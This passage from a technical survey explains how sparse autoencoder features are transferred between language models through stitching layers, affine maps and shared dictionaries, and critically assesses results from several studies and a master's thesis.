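Matching can show that two models share features without transferring anything between them. A more demanding test is to translate an activation from model A, insert it into model B and let B continue the computation. If B still predicts text well, the translated vector carried much of the information that B's later layers depend on.

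### The stitching procedure

The transfer needs an SAE for each model and a stitching layer, which here is a trained map from A's code to B's. It has five steps:

1. Run A on a text up to a chosen layer and record its activation $x_A$.
2. Compute the code $f_A$ with A's encoder.
3. Turn this code into a list with one entry for each feature in B's dictionary, $g = S f_A + c$.
4. Decode the list with B's dictionary, $\hat{x}_B = W^B_{dec}\, g + b^B_{dec}$.
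5. Put $\hat{x}_B$ in place of B's activation at a chosen layer and let B's remaining layers predict the next token.

Training adjusts only the matrix $S$ and the vector $c$. Both models and both SAEs stay fixed.

Suppose that both models represent three concepts: French, computer code and questions. A's SAE lists them in that order. B's SAE lists questions first, then French, then computer code, and its French feature activates twice as strongly as A's. The stitching layer that respects the concepts is

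$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = 0.$$

On a question in French, A's code might be $(2, 0, 1)$. The stitching layer turns it into $(1, 4, 0)$, whose nonzero entries stand for questions and French in B's feature order. Let B's decoder directions be $(1, 0)$ for questions, $(0, 1)$ for French and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for computer code, with no bias. B's decoder then returns $1 \cdot (1,0) + 4 \cdot (0,1) = (1, 4)$, and B continues from that vector.

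### Using one autoencoder before and after fine-tuning

Transfer is easiest when it needs no map between the models. A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two may keep nearly the same basis, and an SAE trained on one may work on the other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project, tested this on the residual stream with SAEs trained only on the base models. It paired Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on maths problems, and Gemma-2b with a version fine-tuned on Python code.

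| SAE applied to | Active features | Explained variance | Rise in loss when spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, maths version | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2b | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2b, Python version | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 |

The Mistral SAE still worked after fine-tuning, with slightly worse reconstruction. The Gemma SAE failed completely. Its explained variance was −10.27, which means that its squared error was about 11 times the variance of the activations, so always predicting the mean activation would have been far more accurate.

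Gemma's weaker transfer was partly predictable from the activations. On the same text, the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The Python version of Gemma had also been fine-tuned twice, because its developer started from the instruction-tuned model. Part of the Gemma dictionary may still have carried over. In a sample of ordinary features, about 10% had activations that correlated above 0.8 between the two models, although the average correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.96 for Mistral.

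Almost half of the Gemma SAE's features were dead on the base model, but only 0.1% were dead on the Python version. A shift in the mean activation could explain this, because it changes the constant part of each pre-activation. The students sampled some of the revived features, and these activated only weakly.

A little further training can repair an SAE that transfers imperfectly. In an informal experiment from 2024, an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B needed only 5 million tokens of extra training to match one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens of the chat model's activations. That SAE was also trained on the residual stream. The student project covered a single residual-stream layer in each model and left MLP activations for future work.

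### Affine maps within a model family

Separately trained models have different bases, so moving an SAE between them requires a map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained affine maps between the residual streams of a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family. One map goes up, $T_\uparrow(x) = P_\uparrow x + c_\uparrow$, and the other goes down, $T_\downarrow(y) = P_\downarrow y + c_\downarrow$. They learn together from the loss

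$$\lVert T_\uparrow(x_A) - x_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(x_B) - x_A \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x_A)) - x_A \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(x_B)) - x_B \rVert^2,$$

with each term averaged over coordinates. The last two terms penalise a round trip that does not return to its starting point.

No sparse code is involved at this stage, so the losses of these hybrids indicate what a dense map can do:

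| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Passing a small model's intermediate representation to a larger model never beat using the small model alone. The GPT-2 hybrid came within 0.01 of the small model's loss.

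The same maps can move an SAE. To apply A's SAE to B, one could map B's activation down, run the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Because both maps are affine, the whole chain collapses into a new SAE for B, with

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc} P_\downarrow, \qquad W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec},$$

and biases that absorb the constants. The features keep their indices, and only their directions change.

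Without further training, the transferred SAEs reconstructed activations poorly. The unexplained share of variance rose from 0.17 on the small model to 0.52 on the large one for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. This is partly because the larger models' activations have more dimensions. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the transferred dictionary can detect and write features only within a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger space.

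They worked better as a starting point. On Pythia-160M, training that began from the transferred SAE reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30 to 50% less computation than training from random weights. This figure includes the computation for the stitch, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not for the small model's SAE. By Chen and colleagues' estimates, training that SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large one, which is more than the method saves. The method therefore reduces total computation only for someone who wants SAEs for both models or already has the small model's SAE. It can also transfer dead features from the small SAE.

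Some kinds of features transferred more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their meaning, such as by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it activated on every version, as a feature for the last comma of a list would, and semantic otherwise. For GPT-2, they compared each feature's contribution to next-token predictions before and after transfer. Structural features mostly kept their role, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

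Directions for particular languages showed the same split. Adding a "German" direction from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model made it answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own direction. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%, a failure that an average over all features can hide.

### Stitching Llama, Qwen and Gemma through sparse codes

Tedeschini studied the full procedure, with an SAE on each side, in a 2025–26 University of Bologna master's thesis, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*. Tedeschini joined models from different families: Llama-3-8B into Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3-8B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-2-2B.

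The SAEs were ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and an expansion factor of 8. They reconstructed the residual stream after a whole transformer layer, not an MLP output. The chosen layers were 70 to 80% of the way through each model, so the first model ran most of its layers before the transfer. Each SAE had activations from 3.84 million tokens of web text, a quarter of which were held back for validation. Judging by Ghosh and colleagues' tests, that is very little data for learning stable features. In a second stage, Tedeschini spliced each SAE into its own model and trained it further on next-token prediction.

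Models from different families split text differently. If one tokeniser splits "milestone" into "mile" and "stone" while the other keeps it whole, every later token sits at a different position in the two models. The stitching layer then receives the state for one word when B should be predicting what follows a different word. Two tokenisers might also produce the same number of tokens but split the word in different places, with one giving "mile" and "stone" and the other "milest" and "one".

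Tedeschini therefore kept only sequences that both tokenisers split identically. Long sequences rarely meet this condition, so Tedeschini had to shorten them from 128 tokens to 32. The filter removed roughly a third of the text, although the thesis's percentages do not quite add up.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid most of this loss by comparing models only at places where a token ends in every tokeniser. They use the activation of the last token before each such place. The number of tokens up to that point can differ between models, but both activations are still computed from exactly the same text. When they chose these places using four models' tokenisers, at least 99.8% were also token boundaries for a further model. However, the method yields pairs of activations at scattered positions and does not by itself provide a way to transfer a whole sequence.

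Tedeschini tested how well the hybrids worked by measuring their loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and their scores on two multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and in MMLU it answers knowledge questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both. The score of the receiving model on its own is in brackets.

| Hybrid | Loss | HellaSwag | MMLU |
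|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B into Qwen2.5-3B | 3.26 (2.23) | 65% (71%) | 42% (64%) |
| Llama-3-8B into Gemma-2-2B | 3.27 (2.42) | 38% (54%) | 28% (52%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma-2-2B | 3.26 (2.42) | 34% (54%) | 25% (52%) |

The Llama–Qwen and Qwen–Gemma hybrids have almost identical losses but different abilities. The Llama–Qwen hybrid kept most of Qwen's HellaSwag score and a good part of its MMLU score. The Qwen–Gemma hybrid was at chance on MMLU, scoring between 19% and 27% in all six variants of the method that Tedeschini tried. A hybrid can evidently predict ordinary text about as well as another while losing the information it needs to answer questions.

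Tedeschini suggests that Llama's representations may be more universal and so easier for other models to use, but one successful source model is too little evidence for that. Some pairs of models may be incompatible. Before choosing their models, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate's residual stream to that of Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often they could match a mapped activation to its own text among 4,096. Each candidate's success rate was either at least 90% or at most 5%.

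Tedeschini's hybrids run from a larger model into a smaller one, and their loss rose by 35 to 46%, or 0.8 to 1.0 in absolute terms. When Chen and colleagues stitched models in the same direction, loss rose by only 8 to 17%, or 0.2 to 0.6. The thesis instead compares its results with the 11 to 39% increase they found when stitching a small model into a larger one. Crossing between model families therefore raised loss considerably more than stitching within one, though differences in training data, context length and method may account for part of the gap.

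The loss of 3.26 also applies only to the filtered text. On unfiltered text, the same Llama–Qwen hybrid appears to have a loss of 10.44, not far below the 11.9 it would get by guessing uniformly among Qwen's tokens. Much of that loss may be an artefact of scoring, which compares the hybrid's prediction at one position with the label for another when the tokenisers disagree. The hybrid scores 65% on HellaSwag, which is made of ordinary, unfiltered text, and it would not do so if it were really close to guessing.

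The thesis also has a more direct sign that concepts transfer between models. Tedeschini gave the Qwen–Gemma hybrid English prompts containing one Chinese word, although the stitching layer had been trained only on English. The hybrid continued "I use my 车 (car) to" with "drive", but it continued "In winter I wear a 外套 (coat) to stay" with "safe". The test used only nine prompts and had no control to show how often the surrounding English alone would have produced a fitting word.

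### How much of a bottleneck is the code?

A successful transfer through a sparse code would be interesting because the code is supposed to be narrow. If a few dozen features are enough to carry what A has computed into B, those features probably correspond to something both models use. In the thesis, however, the code could be very wide on A's side and was unrestricted on B's.

Tedeschini accepted an SAE if it explained more than 90% of the variance and had an average L0 below 0.20. This L0 cannot be a count, since a code with less than one active feature per token could not explain 90% of the variance. Read as a share of the dictionary, it allows

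$$0.20 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 \approx 6{,}550$$

active features for Llama. Llama's activation has only 4,096 coordinates, so the code may hold more nonzero numbers than the vector it describes. The TopK autoencoders in Llama Scope use about 50.

The selected SAEs may have been sparser than the 0.20 limit required. But the selection rule gave more weight to faithful reconstruction than to sparsity. It ranked SAEs by L0 minus 2.5 times explained variance, with the lowest score ranked first. An SAE that explained four percentage points more variance than another would rank above it even with 3,200 more active features.

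On B's side, substituting the stitching layer into B's decoder gives

$$\hat{x}_B = (W^B_{dec} S)\, f_A + (W^B_{dec}\, c + b^B_{dec}).$$

The product $W^B_{dec} S$ is a matrix that maps A's code directly to B's activation. If B's decoder directions span the whole activation space, as they normally do in a wide dictionary, this product can equal any matrix of the right shape, given a suitable $S$, so B's features don't restrict which linear maps are possible. Replacing B's dictionary with random directions could make training easier or harder, but it would not change the lowest achievable loss.

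The toy example shows what this freedom allows. B's three directions satisfy

$$3\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0, 1) - 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0),$$

so subtracting $(3, 4, -5)$ from B's code does not change the decoded vector. The correct code for the French question was $(1, 4, 0)$. The code $(-2, 0, 5)$ also decodes to $(1, 4)$, but describes the text as computer code, with no French and a negative amount of question. B behaves identically in both cases, and so does the training loss. Nothing pushes the stitching layer towards the meaningful code, or towards a sparse one.

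The stitching layer can work without matching individual features. It could reconstruct A's activation from the code, apply a dense affine map, and write the result as any combination of B's directions that adds up to it. If trained optimally, stitching through sparse codes must therefore do at least as well as a dense affine map applied to A's reconstruction. Good performance is evidence that the two residual streams are related almost linearly, but much weaker evidence that A's features correspond to B's.

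The size of the stitching layer adds to the doubt, because with so many free weights it could fit the training text in many ways that have nothing to do with shared concepts. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features and Qwen2.5-3B's has 16,384, so a full matrix between them has about 537 million entries, compared with 8.4 million for a dense map between the two models' activations. The filtered training text contained at most 11.5 million tokens.

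Two of the thesis's variants support this reading. In one, Tedeschini trained A's encoder, the map and B's decoder together as a single block, without first training any SAE. The Llama–Qwen loss was 3.23, compared with 3.26 through the trained dictionaries. Tedeschini takes this small gain as a sign that an affine map between features is nearly sufficient. But the gain is just as consistent with the features being irrelevant, since the block had never learned an interpretable dictionary. The two methods differed more on MMLU, but in no consistent direction. The single block scored 35% for Llama–Qwen, compared with 42% through the dictionaries, and 56% for Llama–Gemma, compared with 28%. That 56% is higher than Gemma's own score, so these results are hard to rely on without repeated runs.

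In the other variant, which began as a configuration error, Tedeschini trained the stitching layer to make B produce token numbers from A's vocabulary, where B's number for one word stands for a different word. B's weights stayed fixed, yet the Llama–Qwen hybrid still scored 45% on HellaSwag. The stitching layer's outputs formed a separate cluster from B's natural states for the same tokens. Training on next-token loss can therefore produce inputs that drive B towards the desired output but don't resemble anything B would compute itself. Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce B's actual activations, which rules out most such shortcuts.

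Transfer between model families does not require a sparse code, because dense maps can also do it. Kim and colleagues connected the residual streams of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo through a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, using one linear encoder and decoder per model and two small networks common to all. When they inserted a translated state into another model halfway through its layers, the next token matched that model's own prediction 72 to 88% of the time. This was 7.5 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the pair, than the rate at which the two original models agreed with each other. The test was easier than Tedeschini's because it translated only the state at the final position and used models that had already passed the compatibility check.

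A real bottleneck would need a restriction on B's side. Researchers could apply a TopK step to the mapped code before decoding it, so that only 50 of B's features can contribute. They could also let each of B's features depend on only a few of A's, which would bring the matrix closer to the one in the toy example. A simpler check, which requires no new training, is to run B on the same text, encode its own activation and see whether the same features are active in the mapped code. Training one dictionary for all the models removes the need for a stitching layer, and *SharedSAE* (2026) reports much stronger correlations between models with a shared dictionary than with separate SAEs matched afterward.

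### What is different at an MLP output

Tedeschini's hybrids replace B's entire residual stream, so everything B knows about the text has to come through the stitching layer. At an MLP output, the transfer replaces a single update. If $r_B$ is the stream that B has computed up to that point, the next layer receives

$$r_B + \hat{m}_B \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad r_B + m_B,$$

where $m_B$ is the output of B's own MLP and $\hat{m}_B$ is the translation of A's. B must process the text itself to produce $r_B$, so both models run in full up to this layer and their positions must still line up. B also keeps everything that its earlier layers have worked out.

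As with splicing, a low loss therefore proves very little. Suppose B's normal loss is 3.00 and the hybrid's is 3.04. Next to Tedeschini's increase of about 1.0 this looks excellent, but B might lose no more than 0.05 if its MLP contributed nothing specific to the text. Three baselines are needed to interpret the result:

| What B receives at the MLP output | Loss in this invented example | Share of the damage avoided |
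|---|---|---|
| its own MLP output | 3.00 | 100% |
| its own output, reconstructed by its own SAE | 3.01 | 80% |
| A's output through a dense affine map | 3.02 | 60% |
| A's output through the two sparse codes | 3.04 | 20% |
| the mean of its own outputs | 3.05 | 0% |

Mean ablation is the right zero point because a stitching layer can match it without using A. If $S$ is zero, the constant $c$ can still make B's decoder return the average MLP output on every token. With zero ablation as the zero point, the stitching layer would get credit for supplying this average, and that credit could be most of the score because MLP outputs can have a large mean.

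Splicing in B's own SAE measures how much B loses through its dictionary alone. A transfer that keeps the code as sparse as that SAE does should not do much better. If an unrestricted stitching layer beats it, the mapped code is probably dense, and the layer is using B's dictionary only as a set of directions.

The dense affine map separates the effect of the sparse codes from the effect of the difference between the models. In the invented example, the dense map raises the loss by 0.02, so A's MLP output contains much of the information needed in B, and going through the codes adds another 0.02. If the dense map had also scored 3.04, the codes would not account for any of the increase. Tedeschini's thesis has no such baseline for its model pairs, so how much the sparse codes degrade the transfer there is unknown.

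Experiments on early layers need one more control. When an MLP's output depends mostly on the current token, a table of the average output for each token can approximate it. A stitching layer could learn that table from A's features for individual words, so only an improvement over the table would indicate that information about the context had transferred from A.

The choice of layers also matters more than it does for the residual stream, because A might use three MLPs, or an attention layer, to add the information that B adds in one MLP. A poor result for a single pair of MLPs would then be weak evidence that A lacks the information. A dense map from A's residual stream to B's MLP output would test this more directly. If it succeeds where the map from A's MLP output fails, A has the information but adds it elsewhere.

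No published experiment appears to have carried an MLP output from one model into another through a sparse code, but suitable models and dictionaries exist. Gemma 2 2B and 9B use the same tokeniser, which removes the need to filter text, and Gemma Scope has MLP-output dictionaries of equal width for both. Chen and colleagues have shown that a dense map connects the two models' residual streams. With the models and dictionaries fixed, only the stitching layer and the dense baselines would need training.

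## Can several models share one dictionary?

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once, which avoids the need for a stitching layer to translate between separately trained dictionaries. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder, because the models' activations have different bases and often different lengths. The models share only the numbering of the features. If feature 512 responds to French in one model, it should do so in the others, and column 512 of each decoder should hold that model's direction for French.

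Models share a dictionary only if training ties their codes together. If each encoder and decoder learned only to reconstruct its own model's MLP outputs, the result would be a set of ordinary SAEs, and features with the same number would have no reason to correspond across models.

### Three ways to tie the codes together

**Crosscoders** compute a single code from all the models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the idea in a note that they describe as preliminary. For models $m = 1, \ldots, N$ reading the same text, a crosscoder computes

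$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^m_{enc}\,x_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_m = W^m_{dec}\,f + b_m,$$

and in its L1 form it minimises

$$\sum_m \lVert x_m - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d^m_i \rVert,$$

where $d^m_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder direction in model $m$. This loss rewards any feature that helps reconstruct at least one model. A feature that only model A needs can have a direction of length zero in model B, so researchers compare the two lengths to find concepts that only one model has. They mostly do this for a model and its fine-tuned version, a practice called model diffing. Because there is only one code, it cannot reveal whether two models would activate a feature on the same words.

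**Universal Sparse Autoencoders** (USAEs) compute the code from one model at a time. In the method that Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, propose, each training step picks a model $i$ at random, encodes its activations with TopK and has every model's decoder reconstruct its own activations from that code:

$$L = \sum_j \lVert A_j - Z_i D_j \rVert_F.$$

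Here $A_j$ holds model $j$'s activations for a batch of inputs, $Z_i$ holds model $i$'s codes, and $D_j$ is model $j$'s dictionary. The loss favours features that can be read from one model and help reconstruct the others. On the final layers of three vision models, codes explained 59 to 77% of the variance in the activations of the model they came from and 25 to 45% in those of the other models.

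*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) gives each model its own code but makes all the models use the same features. It adds up the models' pre-activations for each feature and keeps the $k$ features with the largest sums. Each model then uses its own activation values for those features. The loss rewards each code for reconstructing its own model's activations and for cross-reconstruction, which means reconstructing the other models' activations through their decoders. The main experiments used DINO, a vision model, and the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures.

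### Features that only look model-specific

A crosscoder can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both models have it. One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to a chat model's activation and one of length 0.15 to the base model's. Let $c_{chat}$ and $c_{base}$ be the lengths that the crosscoder writes for it. The loss is

$$(2 - c_{chat})^2 + (0.15 - c_{base})^2 + \lambda(c_{chat} + c_{base}).$$

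As in a single SAE, the best decoder length is the true value minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the crosscoder's decoder length is 1.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Anyone comparing these lengths would conclude that fine-tuning created the concept, although it only strengthened it.

The L1 penalty also allows a shared concept to split into two features. If the concept has length 2 in both models, the penalty for one shared feature is $\lambda(2 + 2)$, ignoring shrinkage. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together add $2\lambda$ each, so the total is the same. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the concept splits, each of the two features looks exclusive to one model.

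Crosscoders trained on a base model and its chat version show both problems. BatchTopK reduces them because it has no penalty on activation size to push weak directions to zero, and because a split concept takes up two of the $k$ places instead of one.

Researchers can also check a suspicious feature without retraining. They use least squares to estimate how strongly the feature's chat direction is present in each model's activations when the feature is active. The base model's coefficient would be 0.075 times the chat model's in the shrinkage example and equal to it in the split example. The check assumes that fine-tuning has left the two models with nearly the same basis.

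Features exclusive to one model may be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active more often than shared ones and to mix several concepts. A plausible explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so training may leave a few exclusive features to cover many differences. One remedy is to designate some features as shared from the start and apply a smaller sparsity penalty to them.

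### Giving each model an equal vote

SPARC's joint selection has a weakness when models differ greatly in scale, because the model with the largest pre-activations decides which features are active. *SharedSAE*, published in September 2026, addresses this by normalising each model's vote. Each model's encoder computes nonnegative activations $a_m$ for all the features, and the method selects

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

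Suppose model A's activations for three features are $(4, 3, 0)$ and model B's are $(0, 300, 400)$. With $k = 1$, adding them directly gives $(4, 303, 400)$ and selects the third feature, which A does not activate. Scaling each vector to unit length first gives $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum is $(0.8, 1.2, 0.8)$, which selects the second feature, the only one that both models activate.

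The normalisation affects only the vote, so A still reconstructs its activation with the value 3 and B with 300. For cross-reconstruction from A to B, the method multiplies A's code by the length of B's pre-activation vector divided by the length of A's. That ratio is 100 here if no pre-activation is negative, so A's 3 becomes 300, the value B's decoder uses.

In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all the models. This prepares the encoders to work alone, since a researcher analysing one model does not want to run three others alongside it. The main terms of the loss are

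$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}), \qquad E(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$ is model $m'$'s reconstruction from model $m$'s rescaled code. The full loss also includes the AuxK term for dead features.

Smaller preliminary runs tested what each part of the method contributes. Without any normalisation, one of the four models, Gemma, supplied 93% of the total vote. Without the steps in which one model selects alone, Gemma's reconstruction score when selecting alone fell from 0.73 to 0.16. Removing cross-reconstruction barely changed how well the models reconstructed themselves, but the variance explained in other models fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

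### Reconstruction and transfer

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have different tokenisers. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time. It covered the residual stream about 85% of the way through each model, at points where all four models had read the same text. The experiment also trained the earlier methods on these models. The table gives averages over the four models, with mean ablation counted as zero loss recovered.

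| Method | Explained variance, own model | Explained variance, other models | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | – | 0.963 |
| *SharedSAE*, each model selecting alone | 0.803 | – | 0.957 |
| *SharedSAE*, joint selection | 0.799 | 0.749 | – |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, each model selecting alone | 0.613 | – | 0.770 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 | 0.663 | – |
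| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – | 0.882 |

Sharing the dictionary therefore reduced the explained variance by about 3% and predictive performance by very little. SPARC and the crosscoder did badly mainly because of Gemma. When selecting alone, SPARC explained 73 to 75% of the variance in the other three models but only 25% in Gemma.

The cross-reconstruction figure of 0.749 overstates how well one model's code can reconstruct another model's MLP outputs. The receiving model helps select the features, and the rescaling step uses the length of the receiving model's pre-activation vector, which would be unknown in a real transfer. In the preliminary runs, replacing this length with a fixed learned scale for each model reduced cross-reconstruction from 0.60 to 0.55.

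The shared dictionary has the same advantage in the comparison with affine stitching. A linear map between the models' activations explained 61% of the variance on average, compared with 73% for an earlier version of the shared dictionary, which did better for all twelve ordered pairs of models. This is surprising because the dictionary's code has only 128 active features, while the linear map can use the whole activation. A TopK encoder can compute nonlinear functions that a linear map cannot, but the information from the receiving model may account for part of the difference.

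In a stricter test, only the sending model selected the features, and each pair of models used one fixed scale. When the researchers decoded the resulting code into the receiving model and let that model continue running, it recovered 92 to 96% of the loss, compared with 95 to 97% with its own code. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the receiving model's normal predictions, which measures how much its next-token probabilities change, roughly doubled.

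This is much stronger evidence of transfer through features than Tedeschini's hybrids provide. At most 128 features carry the information, and the receiving model's decoder uses the same direction for each one as it does for that model's own code. The late layer may have made the task easier, because the residual stream there probably already contains much of the next-token prediction, and models often predict the same word. Still, in the preliminary runs, cross-reconstruction was slightly better halfway through the models than near the end (0.65 compared with 0.60).

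### Does training force the models to agree?

One objection to joint selection is that it makes features agree across models by construction. Suppose a feature is selected on 60 images, and a researcher compares the 50 images that activate it most strongly in each of two models. Both sets of 50 come from the same 60 images, so they must share at least 40, even if the two encoders have learned nothing in common.

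SPARC's ablations show how large this effect can be. For each feature, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues collected the labels of the 50 images that activated it most strongly in each encoder. They measured the overlap with a version of the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets of labels and 0 for sets that share none.

| Feature selection | Cross-reconstruction | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
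| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the overlap, even without any training to reconstruct other models, so these scores don't measure how much the encoders agree on their own.

Letting each model select its own features during testing checks whether the models agree without joint selection. In *SharedSAE*'s tests on language models, SPARC's median correlation between models was 0.94 with joint selection and zero with separate selection. This drop exaggerates the disagreement, because Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary and rarely active features dominated the comparisons between the other three models. On a typical token, the four models still shared 49 of 128 selected features.

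The normalised method degraded less, with its median correlation falling from 0.90 to 0.79 when features were selected separately for each model. On a typical token, 59 of the 128 features selected for each model were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared features alone explained 73% of the variance, close to the 75% explained by the same number of each model's strongest features.

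Matching separate SAEs after training gave a median correlation of only 0.43 between models. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds reached 0.77, slightly below the shared dictionary's result between different models. The shared dictionary removes the disagreement that separate training runs introduce, so its higher correlation does not show that different models resemble each other more than Qwen3 resembles itself.

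Gerasimov and colleagues' crowded plane shows how this could happen. If two models represent the same plane, separate SAEs may divide it along different directions and match poorly. Joint training applies the same division to both models, so the resulting features agree even if that division isn't special in either model. Agreement on new text shows that the encoders can extract the same information from each model, but not that the models have the same basic units.

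Having each encoder select alone also does not remove the influence of training, because the method trains the encoders both to work alone and to produce codes that other models can use. Comparing the decoder directions avoids selection altogether. On the measures used by Lan and colleagues, this comparison gave an SVCCA score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and an RSA score of 0.31, compared with zero. These scores support some common structure, but much less than the activation correlations suggest.

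Another test used Wikipedia text, which was not in the training data. The median correlation was 0.72 when each model selected features on its own, so most of the agreement did not depend on the web pages used for training.

### What a shared dictionary may miss

Few features of the shared dictionary appear to belong to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features were common in only one model's code. With 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still met that definition, 497 were shared, and the rest were too rare to count. The researchers then examined the encoders' responses before any selection for the model-specific features with low or undefined correlations. Only 24 of the dictionary's 32,768 features responded in one model alone, and 21 of those responded only in Gemma.

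The models may have more concepts of their own than the shared dictionary captures, because the method discourages the exclusive features that a crosscoder is meant to find. It gives every decoder direction unit length, so an active feature adds to every model's reconstruction, even if only one model has the concept. During cross-reconstruction, this adds error for the other models. The joint vote also favours features that several models activate. Some model-specific concepts may lie in the variance that the shared dictionary does not explain.

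A test on synthetic data has the same limitation. Its three artificial models had different dimensions but were built from the same 512 concepts. The shared dictionary recovered these concepts as well as separate SAEs did with free matching, so sharing need not lose common concepts. The test cannot show what happens to a concept that only one model has.

### Reusing descriptions and adding models

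A shared dictionary would save work if a researcher could describe a feature once and use that description for every model. To test this, *SharedSAE* sampled 100 features, had a language model describe each one, and scored how clearly the description picked out the feature in each model. About 17% of the descriptions reached a clarity score of 0.9 in at least one model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models, including the one where they reached 0.9.

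Good descriptions therefore transferred well, but most features lacked a good description. Descriptions for separate SAEs passed at similarly low rates, so sharing a dictionary was not the main reason. In another test, the researchers described each of 90 features four times, once from each model's strongest examples. For 88 of them, all four descriptions named the same concept. These features came from a pool mostly chosen for strong agreement between models, so the result is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

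The descriptions could also apply to a model released later. To add a new model, the researchers freeze the existing encoders and decoders and train only a new encoder and decoder for it. The old models select the features in half of the training steps, and the new model selects them in the rest. This teaches the new encoder and decoder to use features that already have numbers and descriptions.

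When one of the four original models was left out and attached later, its dictionary explained 97 to 98% as much variance as its own SAE. This also worked for models unlike the original four. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its blocks, reached 97%, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer with no model in the original group, matched its own SAE. For Gemma, a linear map into an existing model's space reached only 69%, so the new encoder and decoder make a substantial difference.

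Attached models also agreed with the existing ones as closely as jointly trained models did, so agreement probably does not depend on training the dictionary on all the models together. But attachment trains the new encoder to reproduce an existing division into features, so this result does not show that the new model would have produced that division by itself.

### Aligning the models before training the autoencoder

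Kim and colleagues reverse the order. They first learn a dense space shared by their models, then train a single sparse autoencoder on it. The loss for the dense space combines reconstruction within and between models with a contrastive term, which pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

The TopK SAE has 32,768 features and keeps 32 of them active for each input. On the same text, the sets of active features in two models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.59 to 0.61, which means they shared about 24 of their 32 features. Random sets would share almost none. OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train either the shared space or the SAE, had just as much overlap after being attached to the shared space.

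This agreement is mostly evidence about the dense space. When two models produce nearly the same vector for a text, any SAE, even one with random features, will give them similar codes. The method avoids joint selection, but it is still open to the objection that the agreement is forced, because earlier training has already made the vectors similar.

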